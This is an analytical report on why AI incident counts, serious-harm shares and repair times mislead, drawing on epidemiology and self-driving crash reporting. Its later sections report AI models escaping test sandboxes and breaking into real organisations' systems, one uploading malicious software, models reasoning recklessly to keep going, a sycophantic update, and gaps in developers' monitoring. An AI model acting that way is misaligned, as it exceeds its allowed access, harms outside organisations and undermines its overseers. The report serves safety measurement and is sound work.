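*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on insuring AI agents, calls the bias in incident counts "detection investment bias", because companies that invest more in detection find more violations. The report notes that OpenAI's content moderation actions and reports grew 5.1-fold between 2024 and 2025, while daily messages to ChatGPT grew 5.8-fold. Recorded violations per message therefore fell by about 12%. If OpenAI also got better at finding violations, the true rate fell by more.

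The rest of the table is reasoning from the definitions of the metrics, not an established finding. Other researchers have borrowed from epidemiology more generally. Abraham, Chen and colleagues, in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, adapt methods for tracking epidemics to AI incident counts. Tempest-Walters (2026), in *Toward AI epidemiology*, presents the link to medicine as an analogy and argues that researchers must standardise measurement before they can compare populations. For example, researchers could reliably link cholesterol to heart disease only after hundreds of laboratories had adopted a common reference method.

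### Two developers with equally safe systems

Suppose developers A and B each have 10 million sessions and 1,000 true failures, 20 of which are serious and always noticed. A finds 60% of the other 980, and B finds 10%.

| Measure | A | B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Serious failures found | 20 | 20 |
| Minor failures found | 588 | 98 |
| Incidents reported | 608 | 118 |
| Incidents per million sessions | 60.8 | 11.8 |
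| Serious share | 3.3% | 16.9% |
| Serious harms per million sessions | 2.0 | 2.0 |

Developer A looks about five times worse by incident count and about five times better by the share of incidents that are serious. The two errors are the same size because both developers have 20 serious failures, so each extra minor incident raises the count and lowers the serious share by the same factor. Only the rate of serious harms per session shows that the systems are equally safe.

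The serious share uses the same arithmetic as Giuliani's 2007 advertisement. By subtracting it from one, A could advertise that 97% of its incidents are harmless, compared with 83% for B. Unlike the deaths in Gratzer's ratio, A's 20 serious failures are all among the 608 incidents they are divided by. That would no longer hold if a developer divided this year's serious harms by this year's detections and many of the harms came from faults it had found in earlier years.

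Unequal monitoring can also hide a real difference. If B's systems had 10 serious failures instead of 20, B would be twice as safe as A in the way that matters most. But serious incidents would make up 9.3% of B's reports (10 of 108), still nearly three times A's share.

The share of reported incidents that are serious is misleading because developers find serious failures at a different rate from minor ones. If A found 60% of both kinds, it would report 12 serious incidents out of 600, and if B found 10% of both, it would report 2 out of 100. Both would report the true share, 2%. In practice, serious failures are usually easier to notice, so the reported share is normally too high, especially for the developer that searches least.

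*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) uses the OECD's distinction between an AI incident, which leads to harm, and an AI hazard, which could plausibly lead to an incident. A developer that counts hazards as incidents will report more incidents, and a smaller share of serious ones, than a developer that counts only events that caused harm. Other high-risk industries collect near misses systematically, but according to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026), no widely adopted system does so for AI.

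### Choosing a measure of exposure

The rate of serious harms per session corresponds to cancer mortality, because its calculation includes neither minor incidents nor the date of detection. The rate still depends on what counts as a session. If one developer's typical session is a single question and another's is an agent working for hours, equal rates per session mean very different rates per hour of use.

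*The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* (Santoro, 2026) shows that the denominator for a rate of AI harms in health care could be every output a model generates, every clinical decision it assists, or every patient encounter in which it is active. A single hospital stay can trigger hundreds of outputs, so the same harms would produce a far lower rate per output than per patient.

Leaving out exposure can reverse a conclusion. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, point out that a raw count mixes the chance that someone reports an incident, the scale of use, and the frequency of harm per use. They estimated how often chatbots encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it, when American users raised the subject. These harmful conversations rose from 2.4 million in 2024 to 4 million in 2025, but all conversations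 in which users sought support on the subject rose from 4 million to 12 million, so the harmful share fell from about 60% to 33%. These are rough estimates, since they had to apply OpenAI's figures to every other company's chatbots.

### Lead time in fault detection and repair

Suppose the same fault enters both developers' systems on day 0 and causes harm on day 40. Developer A finds it on day 10 and Developer B on day 35, but both finish repairing it on day 45.

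| Interval | A | B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Detection to harm | 30 days | 5 days |
| Detection to repair | 35 days | 10 days |
| Start of fault to harm | 40 days | 40 days |
| Start of fault to repair | 45 days | 45 days |

After detection, A's fault went six times as long as B's without causing harm, but A's users were no better protected. The 25-day difference is entirely lead time. The same 25 days make A look worse on time to repair, because that is also measured from detection.

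Closer monitoring can also shorten the average time to repair by adding easy faults. Suppose developers A and B each have 10 hard faults that take 20 days to repair. A also finds 90 trivial ones that take a day each, and B finds only 10 of those. The average is then 2.9 days for A and 10.5 for B, although both repair each kind of fault equally fast. The direction of the error in this metric therefore depends on which effect is larger.

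Software engineers have separate reasons to distrust repair times. In *Incident Metrics in SRE*, Davidovič used simulations and statistical analysis to show that mean time to recovery is poorly suited to making decisions about service failures or analysing their trends. In *Incident Management Metrics That Matter*, de Vesine and Luck warn that recovery times and raw incident counts produce "spurious insights and perverse incentives".

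Counting from the start of the fault removes lead time, but the developer has to know when the fault started. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review, begun on 23 July 2026, of transcripts from tests in which its Claude models tried to break into simulated computer systems. By the next day the company had found three cases in which a model had reached the internet and broken into a real organisation's systems. Detection took about a day if counted from the start of the review, but months if counted from the earliest incidents, which dated from April.

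Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the day the review began, less than a day after detection but about three months after the first incident. Both figures are accurate, but the time from detection would be a poor guide to how long outsiders were at risk.

Anthropic could date the incidents because it had kept the transcripts. Many companies delete their records too soon to do this. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), which covers ordinary computer intrusions, describes a group of cases in which attackers stayed inside a network for an average of 393 days, while the standard practice is to keep logs for 90 days. A developer with 90 days of logs could not establish that a fault was more than 90 days old.

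Mandiant also reports that intruders went undetected for a median of 14 days in 2025, up from 11 the year before. It attributes the increase to more cases of long-term espionage and of North Korean workers hired under false pretences. The median covers only intrusions that someone eventually found, so better detection of old intrusions could also raise it. Measuring from the start of a fault has the same weakness, because a developer that begins to find its oldest hidden faults will appear to have slowed down.

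### What a weekly check misses

Length-time bias arises when a developer checks its systems at intervals. Suppose a developer examines the latest entries in its logs once a week and finds only the faults that are active at that moment. In a year its systems have 700 faults that last one day and 100 that last two weeks. The developer finds all the long faults but only about one in seven of the short ones, or 100 of each. Half of the recorded faults are therefore long, although only an eighth of all faults are. The recorded faults last 7.5 days on average, compared with 2.6 days for all faults.

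With cancer, the direction of the resulting error is usually clear, because slow tumours tend to be less deadly. AI faults have no such general rule. An agent can delete a database within a minute, whereas a chatbot's bad medical advice might continue for weeks and reach more people the longer it lasts. The next table applies two opposite assumptions to the 800 faults, supposing that the weekly check is the only way to find them:

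| One-day faults that are serious | Two-week faults that are serious | True serious share | Serious share among faults found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 2% | 9% | 6% |
| 2% | 10% | 3% | 6% |

The developer would report 6% in both cases. A competitor with identical systems and continuous monitoring would report 9% in one case and 3% in the other, so it could look worse or better.

Checking a sample of the records has a similar effect, but it favours faults that recur often rather than those that last long. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026), an analysis of that year's incidents with AI agents, notes that OpenAI's monitors covered 20% of samples in the training runs behind two reported cases. If a monitor reads a random 20% and recognises every failure it reads, it has a 20% chance of finding a fault that occurs once and an 89% chance of finding one that occurs ten times.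 Sampling therefore works reasonably well for common faults, but it will usually miss a rare one that does great damage the first time.

### AI has no death certificate

Cancer mortality is a useful check on survival rates because doctors certify deaths whether or not anyone screened the patient. No comparable record exists for harm from AI, and even the people affected by a serious failure can miss it. In one of the three incidents Anthropic found, a Claude model gained access to a database with several hundred rows of an organisation's live data. By the time Anthropic published its account, it had managed to contact two of the three organisations, and neither had detected the intrusion.

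Anthropic had not been looking for such incidents either. It began its review after OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its own models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Without that disclosure, Anthropic's count might have stayed at zero for much longer. Lemieux and Abouzeid report that Anthropic's first scan missed one of four incidents.

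The assumption that A and B always notice their serious failures is therefore too generous. The next table keeps A as it was and varies how many of its 20 serious failures B notices:

| Developer | Serious failures noticed | Incidents reported | Serious share | Serious harms per million sessions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 20 | 608 | 3.3% | 2.0 |
| B | 20 | 118 | 16.9% | 2.0 |
| B | 10 | 108 | 9.3% | 1.0 |
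| B | 2 | 100 | 2.0% | 0.2 |

If B misses half its serious failures, it appears twice as safe as A on serious harms per session, the one measure that was fair before. If B notices only two serious failures, it looks better than A on every measure in the table. The conclusion about incident counts still holds, because A still reports many more. The conclusion about the serious share holds as long as B notices more than a sixth of its serious failures. Serious harms per session remain a fair comparison only for events that become known regardless of how much the developer monitors, such as deaths that lead to lawsuits or failures that shut down a public service.

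### One fault can affect every copy

Tumours in different patients mostly arise independently, but every copy of an AI model shares the same faults. Ezell and colleagues give the example of an update that OpenAI released on 25 April 2025, which made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. That update could be counted as one incident or as one for every conversation it affected.

Anthropic's incident rate also depends on what is counted. The company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents involving six runs, four of which affected the same organisation. One mistake made all three incidents possible by leaving test environments connected to the internet when they should have been sealed off. The rate per 100,000 runs is 0.7 for mistakes, 2.1 for incidents and 4.3 for runs involved.

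The choice of unit can change the serious share even more. Suppose A's 588 minor failures came from 49 faults that each occurred 12 times, while its 20 serious failures each had a separate cause. If A counted faults instead of failures, 20 of its 69 faults would be serious, and its serious share would rise from 3.3% to 29%.

Shared faults also make chance differences between developers larger. If serious failures are independent and a developer has 20 a year on average, its annual count will usually be between 12 and 29. If they instead all come from widespread faults that occur once a year on average and cause 20 serious failures each, the developer has a 37% chance of reporting none in a given year and a 26% chance of reporting 40 or more, so two equally safe developers could easily report 0 and 40.

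Each bias still runs in the same direction, as long as both developers count the same unit. The size of a difference is much less informative, and a year's figures may reflect only one or two faults.

### Detection can prevent later harm

Unlike the two developers in the lead-time example, developers often repair a fault before it causes harm. Early detection then has a real benefit, as it did in the European prostate screening trial. The benefit may well be larger for AI, because one repair can protect every user of a system, while treating a patient helps only that patient. Some developers can also act at the moment of detection. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes an automatic classifier that looks for models trying to escape a test environment. The classifier blocks the action before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person.

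A's low serious share could therefore be partly genuine. If closer monitoring let A prevent 10 of its 20 serious failures, A would report 10 serious incidents out of 598, a share of 1.7%, against 16.9% for B. A would be twice as safe as B, but the serious share would make it look ten times as safe. Serious harms per session would give the correct ratio, 1.0 against 2.0 per million, as long as both developers notice the serious failures that remain.

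Prevention also distorts the average time from detection to harm, because only faults that cause harm have such an interval. A fault that the developer repairs in time is left out of the average. Suppose a developer detects two faults, one 30 days before it would cause harm and the other 5 days before. If repairs take 10 days, only the second fault causes harm, and the reported average is 5 days. If repairs take 40 days, both cause harm and the average rises to 17.5 days, so slower repairs make the developer's record look better.

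Closer monitoring improves this metric only if developers rarely repair faults before they cause harm. A developer that repairs most faults in time could report a shorter average than a careless competitor. Survival analysis avoids this problem by including patients who are still alive, and a fair version of the metric would also have to include faults that never caused harm.

Prevented harms also complicate the incident count. Trout and colleagues note that the figures AI companies publish combine harms that may have occurred with harms the companies prevented, such as by banning an account. If two developers block the same 500 attempts but only one counts them as incidents, that developer will look worse by number of incidents and better by the share of incidents that are serious.

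### Developers choose what to publish

Cancer registries collect cases from many hospitals under common rules, but an AI developer usually investigates its own systems. Lemieux and Abouzeid point out that the developer also controls the record, the labels and the timing of disclosure. An article from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures, argues that the organisations best able to understand these failures are also the most reluctant to document them.

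The published rate therefore depends on one more factor than a hospital's complication rate did:

published rate = true rate × detection sensitivity × share of detected incidents published

Suppose A publishes all 20 of its serious incidents but only one in six of its minor ones. It would then report 98 minor incidents and 118 in total, the same as B. An outsider could not tell a developer that looks hard for incidents and publishes selectively from one that barely looks and publishes everything.

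Developers can improve their safety metrics by changing which incidents they publish, without making anyone safer. They have a reason to publish less if the public judges them by incident counts, but if it uses the share of incidents that are serious, they can lower that share by publishing more trivial ones.

This objection weakens comparisons between developers the most. The calculations for A and B still describe their internal records, but knowing that A monitors more closely is not enough to predict which way a comparison of published figures is wrong, because A may also be more selective, or more open, about what it finds. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), a study of deceptive AI behaviour that users had reported on the social network X, concludes that the true rate is almost certainly higher than its data suggest, but that nobody can determine by how much without the developers' internal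 monitoring data.

Outside testers can remove some of the developers' discretion. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested AI agents in July 2026 and disclosed that they had taken unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, so readers can calculate a rate. Such records are unusual. In *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (2026), internal monitoring had found only 24 of the 480 incidents with a known means of detection. Organisations may rarely find their own failures, or they may find many and publish few.

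## Public incident databases and self-driving crash reports

Outsiders rarely see an AI developer's internal records, so they mostly rely on public databases built from news reports. The two best known are the AI Incident Database, whose editors review articles that volunteers submit, and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which uses language models to sort news stories. When Mengesha and colleagues examined them in 2026, the AI Incident Database held 1,460 incidents and the OECD monitor held 14,530 incidents and hazards. Most events never reach a database, so neither figure is an estimate of how often AI causes harm.

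### How an event reaches a database

Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters that an event has to pass. The last column below gives hypothetical examples of events that fail.

| Filter | What has to happen | How an event drops out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Detection | Someone notices the harm | A borrower never learns that a faulty credit score raised the price of a loan |
| Attribution | Someone recognises an AI failure | A manager blames a member of staff |
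| Recording | Someone makes a record and keeps it | The company deletes its logs after 90 days |
| Disclosure | The record reaches someone who reports it | A legal settlement requires silence |
| Capture | The database picks up the report | The only article is in a language that few contributors read |
| Scope | The event fits the database's definition | Nobody came to harm, and the database excludes near misses |

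Because the losses multiply, an event with an 80% chance of passing each filter has a 26% chance of passing all six. At 50% per filter, the chance is 1.6%, about 17 times lower. A chatbot that shocks an English-speaking user is therefore far more likely to enter a database than a credit model that slowly penalises poor neighbourhoods where people speak another language.

Companies seldom supply the reports themselves. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,901 incidents with the securities filings of the companies involved and found that the companies had reported only 33 (1.7%) there. Some may have disclosed incidents elsewhere, but most incidents become public only when a journalist, a victim or a court reveals them.

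Databases also differ greatly in which incidents they capture. Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, collected 1,331 incidents involving children, of which 1,143 came from the OECD monitor and only 47 from the AI Incident Database. They removed duplicates, so the AI Incident Database may have held more than 47 of these incidents. It also depends on a small group of people, with 123 named contributors making 84% of all its submissions.

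### Why trends may be safer than levels

Mengesha and colleagues estimate harm and exposure separately for two periods and check which grew faster. If both exposure and harm per use are rising, they call the trend "escalating". If exposure is rising but harm per use is falling, they call it "mitigating", even though total harm may still be growing. Two other categories, "concentrating" and "receding", cover falling exposure. They do not classify a trend when the evidence is too weak.

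They trust such trends more than the underlying levels, because a bias that stays constant cancels out:

recorded rate in year 2 / recorded rate in year 1 = (true rate in year 2 / true rate in year 1) × (share recorded in year 2 / share recorded in year 1)

If a database records 1% of incidents in both years, the last term is 1 and the trend is correct, although the level is too low by a factor of 100. For the same reason, it is better to compare a developer with its own past than with another developer. If developers A and B from the earlier example each find a constant share of their own failures, each one's trend is roughly right, but the gap between them is still wrong.

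The method fails when the share of incidents that is recorded changes. If developer B adopted developer A's monitoring, its reported incidents would rise from 118 to 608, and its systems would appear to be "escalating" even though their safety had not changed.

Mengesha and colleagues' study of chatbots and self-harm shows that the share of harms that gets recorded can be unstable. Their estimate of harmful conversations rose about 1.7-fold between 2024 and 2025. But when they used a language model to count the harms described in matching entries in the AI Incident Database, the count was 2 for 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 for 2025.

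Two entries account for almost all of that jump. One covers OpenAI's statement about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thinking, and the other covers an assessment of harmful chatbot personas on several platforms. A company that measures a problem among its users and publishes the result can therefore have thousands more recorded harms than a company with the same problem that never measures it.

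The OECD monitor had a similar problem on a smaller scale. Matching entries rose from 8 to 77, but after Mengesha and colleagues removed duplicates and general articles, only one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025. They use the databases only as a lower bound on harm and base their main estimate on other evidence, which avoids most of the error that comes from reading a trend directly from the database counts.

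Reporting delays also change. Abraham and colleagues found that deepfake incidents from before 2019 often took several years to enter the AI Incident Database, whereas the median delay since 2021 has been one day. When delays shrink, old and new incidents enter the database together, so a count by reporting date rises temporarily, as cancer diagnoses do when screening starts. Abraham and colleagues avoid this by counting incidents by the date they happened.

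### What a ranking of developers measures

MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* uses a language model to classify 1,600 incidents from the AI Incident Database by risk, cause and severity, and it offers a view by alleged developer. It is tempting to read such a view as a safety ranking. But a developer's expected number of entries is:

exposure × harm per use × chance of passing all six filters

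Mengesha and colleagues estimate that OpenAI had about 60% of chatbot use at the end of 2025. If every chatbot were equally safe, OpenAI would have about 12 times as many incidents as a rival with 5% of use. If journalists were also twice as likely to report a failure by the better-known company, OpenAI would have about 24 times as many reported incidents.

Allmendinger and colleagues collected 9,001 incidents from three databases. Among companies registered with the US securities regulator, Alphabet had the most. OpenAI, which was not registered, had more than any registered company except Alphabet, and the next unregistered companies were TikTok, Anthropic and X. These companies are among the most widely used and most closely watched in the industry. Their high rankings are consistent with Allmendinger and colleagues' warning that databases built on media coverage over-represent large,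 English-speaking companies.

The database's "alleged" labels follow a different logic, so Allmendinger and colleagues decided for themselves which organisation had provided or deployed each system. In one case, the database listed the hackers who exploited Meta's AI system as deployers alongside Meta. Allmendinger and colleagues also attribute subsidiaries' incidents to the parent company. Alphabet owns the robotaxi company Waymo, so its total can combine misleading search results, chatbot answers and car crashes.

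The MIT AI Risk Initiative says that its data have sampling bias because reporting is voluntary, and that users should treat patterns as indicative. A ranking by developer can still help a regulator decide which developers to examine, because a widely used product may do the most harm in total even if each use is fairly safe. But the ranking is poor evidence of which developer's systems are safer to use.

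### Self-driving incidents and California's collision reports

Self-driving cars allow a direct test of what a news-based database misses. California requires every company that tests them on public roads to report each collision within ten days and its mileage every year. Abraham and colleagues compared these mandatory reports with 75 self-driving incidents from the AI Incident Database, which had gathered 565 reports on those incidents between July 2014 and February 2025.

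The mean delay between an incident and its report was 170 days. The delay curve that Abraham and colleagues fitted has a median of only about 17 days, so a minority of very late reports must account for most of the average. These delays make the most recent months in the database look safer than they were, so they adjusted the figures for the last six months upwards.

The two sources overlapped for 85 months. The database recorded between 0 and 4 incidents a month, while California recorded up to 22 collisions. The monthly counts had a correlation of only 0.12. Shifting the database counts by two months to allow for slow reporting raised the correlation to 0.20, which was still not statistically significant.

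Abraham and colleagues then sorted each month into one of six phases, such as "rapid expansion" or "endemic and mitigated", according to the number of incidents and the recent trend. They did this separately for each source. The sources agreed in 15.3% of months, when chance alone would have produced agreement in 9.7%. Cohen's kappa puts this on a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement:

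κ = (0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.062

This figure probably makes the database look somewhat worse than it is. The database recorded no incidents in 46 of the 85 months, which put those months in a phase that never occurs in the California data, so the two sources could not agree. Agreement was better but still weak in the other 39 months, at about a third, compared with roughly a fifth expected by chance.

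The two sources also cover different events. The database covers incidents outside California, and its 75 entries include one about the navigation app Waze during a wildfire and another about allegations that Tesla misrepresented its driver-assistance features. Some of the mismatch between the sources therefore comes from their difference in scope, not from collisions that journalists overlooked.

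The database's record on Cruise is harder to excuse. Cruise, a robotaxi company, suspended its operations in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet. Its collisions in the mandatory reports fell from between six and eight a month to almost none. But recorded risk in the AI Incident Database was higher in the six months after the suspension than in the six months before, because media coverage had surged. The increase was not statistically significant, but the database gave no sign that a large fleet had left the road.

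Abraham and colleagues report in their conference abstract that experts reading the same data find changes that the statistics miss. By reading the individual reports, they identified Waymo's first recorded incident in California in 2016, Cruise's arrival in 2022 and its exit in 2023. This is only modest support for expert judgement, since anyone who follows the industry already knew about these events.

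### The US crash-reporting order

Since 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, has required companies to report certain crashes under its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*. The rule produces a large public dataset, whereas frontier AI developers have narrower duties that involve little public disclosure. It covers automated driving systems, which do all the driving, and "Level 2" driver-assistance systems, which control steering and speed but need a human driver to pay attention throughout. A company must report a qualifying crash if either kind of system was in use within 30 seconds of it.

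The reporting threshold is lower for automated driving systems, whose operators must report crashes that cause property damage above a set amount, as well as more serious ones. For Level 2 systems, a crash must be reported only if someone died or went to hospital, an airbag deployed, or a vehicle struck a vulnerable road user such as a pedestrian. Comparing the number of reported crashes between the two technologies would therefore be misleading even if every company knew about every crash.

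NHTSA warns that a manufacturer whose cars have advanced data recording and automatically send data back to it (telemetry) may report more crashes than one with limited access to such data. A manufacturer without telemetry may learn of a crash only if the owner complains, and the owner may not mention that the driver-assistance system was on. This is the same kind of surveillance bias that distorts hospitals' blood-clot rates, but here how thoroughly a company detects crashes depends on its technology.

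According to Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems*, Ford learned of a fatal crash in San Antonio two weeks later, from a social media post, and of another in Philadelphia a month later, when federal investigators contacted the company. A manufacturer that can take weeks to learn of a death probably never learns of many less serious crashes.

Consumer Reports wants NHTSA to make manufacturers find and report their vehicles' crashes if they have the technology to monitor those vehicles. This would stop companies from ignoring data they could easily collect. But it would not help with vehicles that lack telemetry, and it might give manufacturers a reason not to install it.

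*Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that most Level 2 crash reports come from Tesla, and attributes this to the size of Tesla's fleet, not to a higher risk per mile. Better access to crash data could also lead Tesla to report more crashes. The order's data can't show which explanation is right, because NHTSA does not require companies to report how many vehicles they have or how far those vehicles drive.

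Telemetry is less of a problem for automated driving systems, which carry many sensors, but crash reports per mile still seem to vary widely. Mengesha and colleagues attribute 68% of crash reports and about 49% of miles to Waymo. If both shares refer to roughly the same period, Waymo reported about 2.2 times as many crashes per mile as the other operators combined. Waymo may crash more often, drive on busier streets or report minor contacts more thoroughly, but we can't tell which from these two percentages.

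### A change of rules in the middle of a trend

Mengesha and colleagues also used the order's data to estimate a trend. They counted 537 automated-vehicle crashes in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025, while estimated mileage grew from 57 million to 187 million. The rate fell from 9.4 crashes per million miles to 5.4, and they gave a 91% probability that the trend was "mitigating".

But Mengesha and colleagues' calculation does not adjust for NHTSA's change to the reporting rules on 16 June 2025, in the middle of the second year. NHTSA introduced a property-damage threshold for less severe crashes of automated vehicles and stopped requiring several companies to report the same crash. Consumer Reports criticised the new order for dropping some required reports without doing much about underreporting (*Transportation Department Keeps in Place Vital Car Crash Reporting Program*).

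In 41% of the crashes that Waymo has reported, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, neither vehicle's speed changed by as much as 1 mph. If the new threshold removed all such crashes from every company's data, and 60% of the year's miles came after it took effect, the recorded rate for 2025 would fall by roughly 25% with no improvement in safety. Mengesha and colleagues found a 42% fall. Fewer duplicate reports would lower the recorded rate further. A real improvement is still likely, but it could be less than half as large as it appears.

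The mileage estimate has a related weakness. To estimate the industry's total for 2025, Mengesha and colleagues divided Waymo's mileage by the average of its 49% share of miles and its 68% share of crash reports. Using crash reports to estimate mileage assumes that all operators report the same number of crashes per mile, which is the assumption most in doubt. The 2025 rate would be about 4.4 per million miles using the share of miles alone, and about 7.5 using the share of reports alone. Both are below the 2024 rate, so this problem casts more doubt on the size of the decline than on its direction.

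### How Waymo compares its cars with human drivers

Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily, so researchers can calculate its crash rates. The company's own comparison with human drivers covers 271.3 million miles its cars drove without a human driver up to June 2026. It uses the method from *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, a peer-reviewed study in which Kusano, Scanlon and other Waymo researchers analyzed the first 56.7 million miles.

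Counting crashes instead of the vehicles involved makes self-driving cars look more dangerous relative to human drivers. Police recorded 1.9 crashes per million miles nationally in 2022, while Mengesha and colleagues estimated 5.4 for automated vehicles in 2025. A crash between two human drivers involves two human-driven vehicles, whereas a robotaxi crash usually involves one robotaxi and someone else's car. Counting vehicles raises the human figure to 3.3.

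The larger problem is that people don't report many minor crashes to the police. Waymo's page cites an NHTSA estimate that 60% of crashes involving only property damage go unreported, and elsewhere gives the figure as 69.7%. If 60% of all crashes were missing, the human rate would be 8.3 crashes per million miles, and at 69.7% it would be 10.9. Automated vehicles could therefore look worse or better than human drivers depending on a correction that nobody can measure precisely.

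Waymo's main comparison leaves out property-damage crashes and uses more serious outcomes:

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference | Correction to human rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower | 32% of crashes assumed unreported |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower | None |
| Airbag deployed in the Waymo or benchmark vehicle | 0.05 | 1.06 | 95% lower | None |
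| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower | None |

The human rates come from police records for the areas where Waymo operates. Waymo restricts them to passenger vehicles on similar types of road, leaving out freeways, and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most.

Waymo assumes that police records contain only 68% of human drivers' injury crashes, so it divides the recorded rate by 0.68. Without this correction, the human rate would be about 2.56 per million miles, and Waymo's would still be 74% lower, instead of 82%. That remaining advantage would disappear only if Waymo were missing about three quarters of its own injury crashes, which is implausible for cars covered in sensors.

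Airbag deployments are a useful measure because they are hard to miss and do not depend on anyone's description of an injury. They serve part of the same purpose as death certificates in cancer statistics, since they usually leave a record however closely anyone is looking. Waymo applies no underreporting correction to these crashes because no estimate exists of how many go unreported. If police records miss some, the true human rate is higher and the comparison understates Waymo's advantage.

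The city figures suggest that injury reports are the less stable measure. The human injury rate in San Francisco is 2.7 times the rate in Los Angeles, but the airbag rate is only 1.6 times as high. Waymo's advantage therefore varies more between the cities for injury crashes (90% in San Francisco and 65% in Los Angeles) than for airbag crashes (84% and 77%). San Francisco may really have more crashes that injure people without setting off an airbag, for example because it has more pedestrians. But Waymo applies the same 32% for underreporting everywhere, although it acknowledges that underreporting may differ between places.

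Crashes that cause serious injuries are even harder to overlook, but they are rare. Waymo had about 3, while human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance. That difference is far too large to be chance, although a few more crashes would noticeably change the percentage difference. Waymo also leaves a crash out of this category until it has the police report, which could make its rate slightly too low.

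Insurance claims provide a check on Waymo's crash reports because the other party files them. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles that found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than for human drivers. Compared with people driving the latest cars, the reductions were 86% and 90%. The study is not fully independent, since Waymo collaborated on it with the insurer Swiss Re, but unreported crashes would be unlikely to explain such a large gap.

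Some remaining differences are unrelated to reporting. The human average includes drunk and distracted drivers, and Waymo's benchmark does not adjust for the time of day. Robotaxis also travel empty between passengers, while a human-driven car always has someone in it who could be hurt, so injury counts favour Waymo somewhat even if it drives no better.

The same method cannot yet rank self-driving companies, because it works only for those that publish their mileage. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) needs no mileage data because it compares the mix of crash types across every company that files reports under NHTSA's order. This comparison shows which kinds of crash are most common for automated vehicles, but not which company crashes most often.

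## Monitoring and disclosure by AI developers

Companies that run self-driving cars in the United States report crashes under one federal rule, but developers of general-purpose AI models mostly decide for themselves what to look for, how many records to check and what to publish. These choices can lead to different public records of the same underlying failure, as happened in 2026 after one outside testing firm, Irregular, ran hacking exercises on several developers' models.

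*Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini broke into three real companies' systems during security tests in May. It guessed passwords in one case and used credentials from a public repository in the other two. The models were not supposed to have internet access during the tests, but a fault in the set-up allowed it. Irregular confirmed that the same security problems had led to similar incidents with other developers' models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had also had breaches in tests that Irregular ran.

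### Two decisions about the same kind of failure

Anthropic began searching its records on 23 July and published three incidents a week later. Irregular says it notified all the relevant developers in late July, but Google confirmed its own three incidents only on 18 September, after the Wall Street Journal reported them. For seven weeks, the public record therefore showed three such incidents at Anthropic and none at Google.

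Google's reason was that it did not consider the episode an example of misalignment. It called the episode "mistaken identity", according to Bot Mutiny's *Google Gemini Got Into 3 Real Companies' Sites in a Test* (2026), which summarises reports by The Verge and the Journal. Gemini had mistaken the sites for part of the exercise and stopped once it identified them as real. This differs from the worst of Anthropic's cases, in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public repository and 15 real systems installed it.

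Anthropic also described its incidents at first as closer to operational failures, but it published them anyway. After a longer investigation, it concluded that its models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. A developer that publishes only what it has already classified as misalignment would have left these incidents out in July, and might never have done the investigation that changed the classification.

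OpenAI published its policy on such reports, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, on 16 September, along with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months. According to Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, the company is also introducing an internal process for reporting safety problems. OpenAI selects what it reports, so six published examples in six months do not amount to a rate of one a month. Any policy on reporting misalignment also depends on how the developer classifies borderline cases like Google's.

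### How much developers check

Before July, Anthropic watched some high-risk evaluations as they ran. For the rest, it generally ran automated reviews afterwards on only a sample of transcripts. It admits that its security work had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by other firms. It has since extended its after-the-fact monitoring to most other internal use of its most advanced agents. An earlier Anthropic risk report lists several other kinds of monitoring, including checks on proposed code changes and a channel for reports from outside users.

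OpenAI's monitors covered 20% of samples in the training runs behind two of its reported cases, as Lemieux and Abouzeid noted. Google's statement about the Gemini incidents, as Sabin reports it, doesn't include the number of test runs reviewed. The three companies' disclosures differ too much to support a ranking, since one covers evaluations, one covers training, and one has no number. None of them shows how much customer traffic the company monitors.

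Even extensive monitoring can have large gaps. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic's classifiers did not run on traffic from its human feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026. Roughly 50,000 people had access and generated about 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both blocking and logging, so the logs would have shown no violations on these platforms whatever people had asked.

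Anthropic's August 2026 risk report has a section on unrestricted agents that ran unmonitored with access to sensitive resources, according to the contents list in Zvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*. A developer that publishes gaps in its monitoring will seem to monitor less well than one that has the same gaps but doesn't mention them.

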